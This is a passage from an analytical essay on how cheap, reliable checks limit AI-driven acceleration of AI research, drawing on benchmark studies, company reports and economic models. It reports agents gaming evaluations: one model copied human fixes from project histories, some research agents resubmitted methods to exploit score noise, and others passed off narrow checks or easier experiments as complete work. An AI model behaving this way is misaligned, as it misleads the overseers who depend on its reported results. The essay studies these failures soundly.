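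He bases this on what he has seen models do. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, though he had expected a factor of four. On two large projects of this kind, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They write tests and then improve the program against them for a very long time, so they usually correct bad decisions. He still had to remind them to keep going, because they tended to treat the work as finished too early.

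*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute raises its measured ability, and that tests with modest limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

Greenblatt has not measured the gaps between his tiers, and the tiers differ in more than how easily work can be checked. Easily checked software also tends to be easier for an agent to build in small, separate pieces. Competition mathematics fits his guess poorly, because it is one of the areas where reasoning models do best even though users have no answer key. The missing check may matter less on a short problem than on a project lasting months, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything built on it.

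### How good is the learned check?

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) examines what eight models do with the extra compute at higher reasoning-effort settings. On SWE-bench Pro, all eight checked their own work more at their highest setting than at their lowest, including on tasks that they solved at both settings and tasks that they failed at both. The extra checking therefore often left the result unchanged.

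Some of these checks were wrong. In one command-line task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the official test showed that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. In a repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but deleted part of the project's history that the official test required. Its lower-effort run passed.

Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a correctness check rejected the attempt. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, which is nearly guaranteed because the method keeps any early success and otherwise ends at the highest effort. It also cost less for most of the proprietary models, which is the more useful finding. But the method needs an outside verifier, which users often lack.

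Longer reasoning may help most when that verifier is missing. Latitude's *Reasoning effort only matters without tests* describes a software vendor's trial on a single bug. The model fixed the bug every time at every effort level when it had tests, but its success rate rose with effort when the tests were hidden. One bug is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if a model's own checking partly replaces an outside check.

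### Does the skill transfer?

Transfer of the learned skill matters most for tasks that can't be checked even during training. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asked how much improvement on automatically graded tasks would carry over to other tasks. She also asked which tasks beyond mathematics and code developers could grade automatically, and pointed out that having a definite answer isn't enough to make a task automatically gradable. For example, finding out whether a chemical reaction produces a certain substance takes a real experiment.

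Toner already saw some skills carrying over from checkable tasks to others. Going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into parts are useful in almost any field. Researchers had also found that adding more code to a model's early training improved its logical reasoning on other tasks. Her best guess was that developers would find automatic checks for only a small share of what people want from AI, but that the skills models learned on those tasks would let developers train them for many others with small, hand-made sets of examples.

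In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's answers to open-ended ones. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same method and the same number of prompts. One copy trained on competition mathematics, with rewards for right answers. Another trained on open-ended chat prompts, with rewards from a reward model. An AI judge then compared their chat answers with those of other models.

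| Share of comparisons won | Before training | Trained on mathematics with a verifier | Trained on chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The mathematics training produced 45% of the chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Training a model on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects didn't close the gap. That model scored 30.3% and 65.0%, almost the same as the model trained only on mathematics.

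Chat training also improved mathematics. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the model scored 71.6% before training, 79.2% after chat training and 79.8% after mathematics training, even though the chat training used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself favour correct reasoning. Another possibility is that both kinds of training mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

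Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for that second explanation. They trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. They then grouped the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy and found an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the solutions after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 solutions to the same question before training. But a strategy that the untrained model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, so many of these may not have been new.

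In their mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that worked best across the practice problems, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training keeps only A and B. The model then uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Its success rate on a new task that needs A rises from 50% to 62.5%, but on a task that needs C it falls from 20% to zero, and more sampling cannot raise it.

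Actual training is less extreme, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. With one attempt per problem, the trained models usually did better, but with 1,024 attempts the untrained models often solved more, especially in mathematics. On one puzzle where success was rare, the trained Qwen model did better with both one attempt and 1,024. So training can improve a model's first answer while making the model less useful to a developer who can generate many answers and check them.

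### One model at several reasoning efforts

Comparing one model's scores at several effort levels shows which kinds of work benefit from longer reasoning. NC-Bench, a benchmark site, tested the Inkling model with reasoning on and off. *Argo-Bench* (2026) covers professional data work at large companies, and FutureSearch tested web research.

| Kind of work | Model | Settings | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
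| Reasoning problems (NC-Bench) | Inkling | Off, on | 64.9%, 86.0% |
| Creative writing (NC-Bench) | Inkling | Off, on | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, extra high | 85%, 82% |
| Data work (*Argo-Bench*) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low, medium, high | 18.3, 26.9, 26.2 |
| Web research (FutureSearch) | GPT-5 | Low, medium, high | 49.6%, 48.6%, 48.1% |

The drop on command-line tasks amounts to three tasks out of 89, with one run each. Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. Their results on code also show that a high score can mislead. On the original SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the human fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When the researchers removed the histories and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to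 59.1%.

*R2-Write* (2026) compared several open-weight models with reasoning on and off and found small gains on two writing benchmarks, much smaller than those in mathematics. Inkling's flat score could mean that reasoning doesn't improve its writing, or that the test can't detect the improvement. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), turning reasoning on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from about 18 to between 31 and 35, but OpenAI's o3 scored about the same at its low, medium and high settings.

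Professional work doesn't divide neatly into checkable and uncheckable tasks. *Argo-Bench* found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in reasoning effort, and that going from high to extra high effort added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. FutureSearch found that higher effort helped both Claude 4.6 models on web research but not Claude 4.5 Opus or any other company's model. Something in how Anthropic built the newer models made longer reasoning useful there. The cause could be transfer from checkable tasks or direct training on web research, and outsiders can't tell which.

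### When attempts are too poor to grade

An experiment from August 2026 challenges the idea that some tasks can't be checked at all. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The code had to train a small network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two players then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each planned its moves with a tree search. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct version and scored three attempts by each model against them.

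The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. But when attempts were graded only as right or wrong, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier correctly but made other basic errors. One attempt by o1 was the first to include a real search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with subtle errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two players cooperate instead of compete. All three GPT-5.6 attempts largely succeeded.

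The researcher concluded that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuited to automatic rewards only because the attempts were so poor. A check gives a developer nothing to train on when every attempt gets the same score. If the same is true of research judgment, models may be improving at it in ways users can't yet see.

The experiment supports the point about hidden progress, though it covers one task with a list written by one person, and later models may have seen the original paper or copies of its code in training. It is weaker evidence about research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The 2018 paper describes what a correct version does, so someone who understood it could have written the 14 requirements before any model made an attempt. Nobody can write such a list for the best next experiment, even if models' attempts improve, because researchers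 disagree about it and the evidence arrives years later.

The foundation from the earlier example could train a model on its old grant proposals, using how the projects turned out as a partial answer key. But it knows the outcomes only of projects it funded, there may be a few hundred of them, and luck affects each one. Such training might improve the model's first recommendation, but the foundation would still have no way to check a new recommendation.

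Greenblatt thinks taste is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mainly from early training on large amounts of text, or from practice in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He thinks progress in that early training may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If this explanation is right, more practice on mathematics and code would do little to improve taste in choosing experiments.

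### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also try to create training rewards for open-ended work with rubrics, which list requirements and assign points to each. An AI judge marks which requirements an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. For the foundation's memo, a rubric might give points for comparing the two budgets, checking whether each planned sample is large enough, and naming the most likely reason for each project to fail.

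A rubric breaks a broad question like "how good is this memo?" into narrower ones, which a judge can often answer more reliably. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, scoring three criteria separately made the judge slightly more accurate. A rubric also gives partial credit, as the 14 requirements did, so training can begin before any attempt fully succeeds. A program can check some requirements without a judge. Toner notes that the Allen Institute for AI trained a model on instructions of this kind, such as writing to a set length or including certain words.

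A memo can meet every requirement and still recommend the wrong project. Training rewards whatever earns points, so over many rounds it can find answers that the judge overrates, as best-of-n does with a very large number of samples.

Yin and colleagues' chat experiment also trained on a learned judge's scores, though its reward model scored whole answers instead of using a rubric. The gains on open-ended chat kept growing as they added prompts and training steps. The AlpacaEval score was 34.8% with 1,000 prompts, 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. When they replaced the AI judge with one from another company, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one fell from 31 points to 13. Since AI judges did all the scoring, some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that AI judges score highly.

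Even a very good rubric would mainly move a task from Greenblatt's hardest tier to the middle one, where a developer can train on the task but the model still has no reliable check while it works. He guesses that the gap between these two tiers is smaller than the gap between the middle and easiest tiers. A developer could also use the rubric at run time to choose among samples, but the AI judge applying it would have the same weaknesses as any other AI judge.

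## Which AI research tasks can be checked cheaply enough?

AI research ranges from speeding up a piece of code to deciding which model to train next, and some of this work is much easier to check than the rest.

In the April 2026 Redwood Research post that sorted tasks into three tiers, Greenblatt thought that little AI research belonged in the easiest one. Research at AI companies usually takes either expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try, how to set it up and what the result means. His easy tier includes writing faster versions of existing code, building well-specified internal tools, and some experiments with prompts and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). He was unsure about training environments and data, and he excluded many changes to full-scale training runs.

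The table extends his list to the choice of research direction and adds the likely errors of each check, which he did not estimate.

| Research task | What a check costs | How the check goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code with unchanged behaviour | Little. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs and time them | Rarely, though it can miss faults that appear only at full scale |
| Internal tools | Little, if the developer can say exactly what the tool should do | Tests miss rare faults, especially when many processes run at once |
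| Prompt and scaffold tuning | Little to moderate. Run a benchmark | The best-scoring version is often partly lucky |
| Small training experiments | Moderate. Train for minutes or hours on a few chips | The result may not hold for larger models |
| Training environments and data | Moderate to high. Read the tasks, or train a model on them | Reviewers and tests both miss flaws |
| Changes to full-scale training runs | Very high. Train a large model again | Rarely, for the model in question |
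| Choice of research direction | Very high. Pursue it for months or years | Often, and experts disagree about the verdict |

### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt's agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. One program matched or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked mostly worse than the best open-source project of its kind. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing instructions about what to pursue and which measures to use.

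He also gave the agents the AI research task of improving something that people had already optimised heavily. The results were easy and cheap to check, yet the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and a lot of it waiting for runs to finish. A cheap check can show which adjustments work, but it doesn't supply a better idea, and p in the earlier cost formula stays close to zero for attempts without one.

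These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose not to name, so outsiders can't verify them. Greenblatt also estimates that the 50% time horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. He guessed earlier that it is 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's, so his estimates imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between those software tasks and typical work at an AI company.

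### Faster code with the same behaviour

Rewriting code to run faster has an unusually good check, because the slow version already gives the right output for any input. Greenblatt suggests that a model could write an optimised version of an experiment and compare it at small scale with a slow version that people know to be correct.

Anthropic runs a test of this kind each time it releases a model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

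Anthropic reported these figures for its own models. It warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. Code for large training runs probably leaves less room, because engineers have already worked hard on it. The comparison between models is more informative because each one faced the same task.

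Some ways of speeding up training also change its result. For example, a training run can go faster if its machines wait less for one another, but some of their updates then use slightly outdated information. Because the new code's output may differ from the old code's, the developer needs to know whether the difference harms the finished model. Greenblatt gives this as one reason why much optimisation of full-scale runs falls outside his easy tier.

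### Internal tools and data systems

Some internal software is checked continuously. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's public interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The error count is easy to measure, and a drop in it is a fairly trustworthy sign that the fixes worked.

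Tests and reviewers miss other faults. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran it on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had let through, and missed the rest.

Programs that handle many operations at once are especially hard to test, because a fault may appear only when two operations overlap in a certain way. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two such faults. The researchers gave an automated research system $50 to build a fast key-value store, a database that looks up each item by its name. The store was fast but lost some updates, because the instructions, written in ordinary language, allowed a weaker consistency guarantee. In another experiment, the system wrote an efficient program with a timing fault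 that its tests didn't detect, and the researchers found it by reading the code.

The speed measurements were accurate but slow. Measuring one candidate with different numbers of simultaneous threads took about four hours, so the whole search ran for weeks. At that rate, testing 100 candidates on one set of machines takes nearly 17 days. A faster model wouldn't shorten this, because running the benchmark takes up the time.

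Zheng and colleagues propose having a separate model read each candidate's code and discard unpromising candidates before the benchmark is run. This is the two-stage checking described earlier, with machine time in place of expert time. They have not shown that a model can judge candidates well enough, and they list this as an open problem.

For correctness, they propose a program that searches for counterexamples, followed by a formal proof that the code meets its specification. In their early experiments, writing the proof used many more tokens than writing the code. An earlier project that verified the core of an operating system needed 13 times as much proof as code. Formal proof therefore lets a developer check code with inference compute instead of expert time, as long as someone has written the specification correctly.

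### Tuning prompts and scaffolds

A developer can test a new prompt or scaffold by running a benchmark, without training a model. But if the developer tries hundreds of versions and keeps the best, part of its lead over the others will be luck.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of how much imperfect checking hurts AI agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. The agents wrote many solutions to each competition and submitted the one that scored best on their own validation data. Submitting whichever of those solutions scored best on the hidden test would have raised the share of competitions in which they won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

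As a remedy, He and colleagues suggest using a score that takes little compute to decide what to try next, and a separate test, kept out of the search, to decide whether a result is real. This only stops the developer from mistaking a lucky score for a discovery; it doesn't make the score more accurate.

### Why a full-scale training run makes a poor check

A full-scale training run measures almost exactly what a developer wants to know, which is how good the large model will be, but each run is expensive.

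If one proposed change in 20 improves the model and testing each change takes a $10 million run, finding a useful change costs an average of $200 million, even if AI proposes the changes for free. The developer could test several changes in one run, but a single result wouldn't show which of them helped.

Now suppose that each proposal is first tested in a $10,000 small run, which lets through 80% of the useful changes and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, 40 of the 50 useful changes pass, along with 95 of the other 950. The developer then does 135 full-scale runs and finds 40 useful changes, spending about $34 million per useful change.

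| Small run used for screening | Full-scale runs per useful change | Cost per useful change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $200 million |
| Approves 10% of useless changes | 3.4 | $34 million |
| Approves 1% of useless changes | 1.2 | $13 million |

With the 10% screen, the small runs make up less than 1% of the total, so using less compute for proposals or small runs saves almost nothing, while making the small runs more accurate saves a lot. Extra inference compute therefore speeds up this kind of research mainly if it helps the developer predict the results of large runs from small ones.

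*AutoRL* (November 2026) describes several systems that try to check training choices with little compute. One tests each training plan with short runs on a small sample of data before starting the full process. Another learns from rough, low-compute experiments which compute-heavy settings are worth trying.

### When small runs predict large ones

A small run is reliable when the result doesn't depend on size. For example, it can show that a program crashes or that two versions of a program give the same output. It is less reliable for predicting whether a training method will help a larger model, because the larger model may already have the ability the method teaches or may fail in a different way.

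A score that is accurate for small models can overstate how well a method will work on large ones. Anthropic's researchers wanted to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels, and they measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

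Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with transfer. Two of the three work with Anthropic, and the agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the process worked as follows:

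1. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.
2. An agent proposed a training method, and a separate model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

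On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed while neglecting one benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise.

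For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This supports using small runs to screen methods, but only when model size differs by less than a factor of ten, and the gap to the largest AI models is much bigger.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, noise alone would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability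 check and scored above zero, so any method that did both would have won.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. When each test takes half an hour, a good starting direction matters less, because the agents can quickly try many others. But people had already made the hardest choices by deciding which behaviours to study and which benchmarks to use.

Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

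Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a large model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Checking was quick despite the model's size because the best solution adjusted an already trained model using only about 2,400 examples. When a change takes little training, the developer can test it directly on the large model instead of predicting the result from smaller runs.

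Problems that take longer to appear are harder to fix through repeated testing. In 48 hours, an agent can fit in 96 half-hour runs, but only one test of behaviour that appears after two days of work. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such problems than on general abilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Training environments and data

A training environment combines a task with a check that rewards success, and the check may itself be wrong. Greenblatt was unsure how to classify the work of developing environments because it isn't easy to tell whether one is sound. It is also unclear how much harm it does if a fairly large share of them have serious flaws. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, which suggests that even careful people produce many flawed ones.

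The October 2026 paper *Infinity Machine* describes a system that tests its own checks. One agent picks an open problem and writes a verifier for it, along with at least four test cases with known verdicts. A program confirms that the verifier judges those cases correctly. Another agent then tries to construct wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Having an agent attack the verifier is more useful than running the test cases. A verifier that accepts a fifth of wrong answers would still reject three out of three randomly chosen wrong answers about half the time, but an agent looking for a loophole is more likely to find it. The system only takes on problems whose best known result is an object or number that a program can check exactly, so it avoids the environments that are hardest to judge.

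*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) tried a wider range of tasks. Its system could write a complete task, including the scoring program, for a simple geometric problem such as packing circles, but it sometimes failed to produce a working version of larger machine-learning tasks. The paper warns that its scoring programs may miss errors in method or reward shortcuts, and recommends that people inspect any result that passes.

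### Choosing what to work on

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions whose answers could not be scored automatically. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

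Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, rented chips and full internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

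The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same problems, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

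In this failure, an AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, whereas in the earlier example of the foundation nobody could recognise the better answer. The agents added caveats and made smaller claims but kept the same basic approach, so more rounds of checking couldn't help.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a generator-verifier gap and suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A useful test would include some good papers.

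Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got much better results.

| | Fixing known bad behaviour | Answering an open research question |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents received | Three to five benchmarks to improve | A question |
| What judged an attempt | A program, within about an hour | AI reviewers during the work, the original authors at the end |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for each behaviour | One paper, revised many times |
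| Result | Beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks | Two clear rejections |

The contrast suggests that cheap checks may explain much of the difference, but it doesn't prove it, because the open questions also demanded a new contribution, while an agent could fix bad behaviour by adapting published methods. The result is early evidence, since there were only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published the reviews and logs that they could.

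*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from five open-ended tasks with no explicit score, on which a group of agents recovered known findings and made new ones. The recovered findings are easier to check because the researchers can compare them with the published ones. Readers must rely on someone's judgment that the new findings are correct and worth having.

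Even conference review is an unreliable check. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Those figures imply that a paper one committee rejected had about a one in six chance of acceptance by the other. A developer who submitted ten such papers would have a good chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce only that one.

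### Smaller decisions during research

Research also involves many small choices, such as what to try after a failed experiment. Anthropic tested Claude on these choices using 129 moments from its researchers' sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the end of the session, compared the suggestion with what the person had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

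Anthropic chose those moments because the person had done badly. In 127 other moments where the person's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Both results rest on Anthropic's data and on an AI judge, which may prefer suggestions from a similar model. They suggest that AI could catch some bad decisions, but don't show that it makes better decisions overall.

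Extra work can partly make up for poor judgment. When Greenblatt automated some of his own safety research, his agents often made bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He compensated by having them work much more thoroughly, including running many low-value experiments. The system could then do relatively straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. This replaces some judgment with inference compute, but it works only while each extra experiment takes little compute.

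Agents also make mistakes when they check their own work. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) tested nine agents on open research problems and examined 64 of their 105 submissions by hand. Agents often treated a narrow check as proof that the whole task was complete, or replaced the required experiments with fewer or easier ones. One agent trusted its own checking program through several later reviews without noticing that the program didn't cover the original plan.

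Such errors are most dangerous where nobody else can check the work well either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to check. Agents and people could overlook the same systematic error and become confident in a wrong conclusion. The paper argues that this is worse in one respect than finding no solution, because a developer who finds no solution knows that they don't have one.

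### How often people step in

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) bases this claim on the company's own measurements and reports that, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

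A researcher who redirects an agent halfway through a task has to follow the work closely enough to notice a problem, which takes skilled time. If each task needs this attention, a company can't run a thousand times as many tasks just by buying more inference compute.

An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the success rates. The excluded tasks are probably the hardest to check, so the published rates may overstate how well agents do on research in general. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months, but these figures have a similar weakness because Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded.

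OpenAI also classified the text that its agents wrote by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the text, which is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

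### More results than anyone can check

Research agents outside the large companies have the same problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems to see what a reviewer could inspect. The code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Only 38% had a reported method of checking whether a result was new. The survey's first and second readers agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code, so the figure for novelty checks is less certain.

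Nine of the systems ran a complete research loop without people. Seven of them only repeated runs mechanically, and another had a check that only its creators vouched for. The only one with an outside check in its loop was a materials-science project that predates language-model agents and tested its ideas with physical measurements. Ding and colleagues find that the best-supported discoveries by newer systems also come from fields with a built-in verifier, such as formal proofs and programs that a computer can score.

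Writing a paper now takes very little compute. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that produced papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Reviewing those 100 papers at two hours each would take an expert five weeks of full-time work. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, each review would cost $300, 20 times as much as a $15 paper.

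## How much can cheap checking speed up AI research as a whole?

If AI could do all the easily checked parts of AI research almost instantly, research as a whole might go 1.4 times as fast or many times as fast, depending on how much the work AI does well can substitute for the work it does badly.

Takeoff models, which forecast how quickly AI will speed up its own development, depend on an estimate of how much more research a company gets done when it uses more inference compute. That estimate is misleading if it assumes that extra inference compute increases output at the same rate in all research.

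### Why one exchange rate is not enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the AI labour available for research as

C^γ × K

Here K is the inference compute used for research, and C is e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The constant γ sets how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of it. They take γ to be 0.15 to 0.3, from Villalobos and Atkinson's results, and estimate that C grows as training compute to the power of 6.5. AI labour then grows as training compute to a power between 1 and 2, so the exchange rate is between 1 and 2 for every task. They warn that their value of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

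Suppose a company uses 1,000 times as much inference compute on each research task. The table compares a single exchange rate of 1.5 with what the evidence in earlier sections suggests for different kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute that helps | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with one exchange rate | All of it | 100 times |
| Tasks with a cheap, reliable check | All of it | 100 times |
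| Longer reasoning without a check | About the first 30-fold | 10 times |
| Choice of research direction | Very little | Very little |

The exchange rates differ less across kinds of work than the spans do. For the last two kinds, an economic model with a single exchange rate overstates what a company gains from running more copies of its AI and understates what it gains from a better AI model, which no amount of inference compute can replace.

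### The bottleneck arithmetic

Let s be the share of research time that goes into cheaply checked work, and suppose that AI does this work m times as fast. If nothing can replace the other work, a project that took one year now takes (1 − s) + s/m years, so the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

With s = 0.3 and m = 100, research goes about 1.42 times as fast. Making the checkable work infinitely fast would raise this only to 1.43. Finding a cheap check for another fifth of the work, so that s = 0.5, would raise it to 2.0. Under this assumption, a company gains much more from finding cheap checks for new kinds of work than from using more inference compute on work it can already check.

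In the opposite case, a company can do more of the fast work to make up for doing less of the slow work. For example, it might run thousands of small experiments instead of thinking hard about which large one to run. Economists often describe this trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. The speed-up is then m^s, which is about 4 for the same values of s and m. It has no upper limit, and reaches 63 if m is a million.

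A constant-elasticity function covers both cases:

((1 − s) + s × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If checkable work becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, the company uses about σ% more of it relative to the rest. Setting σ to 0 gives the first formula, and as σ approaches 1 the result approaches m^s.

| Elasticity σ (with s = 0.3) | Checkable work 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
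|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 13.7 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the speed-up can never exceed (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

All these figures are for the case where people move freely from the work AI has taken over to the work it hasn't. If programmers can't switch to judging research directions, the gain is smaller. With σ = 0.25 and nobody changing jobs, even doing the checkable work infinitely fast would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.13.

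The value of 0.3 for s is only an example, since Greenblatt did not estimate the share of AI research that is easy and cheap to check.

### Evidence on the elasticity

The most direct estimate comes from ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

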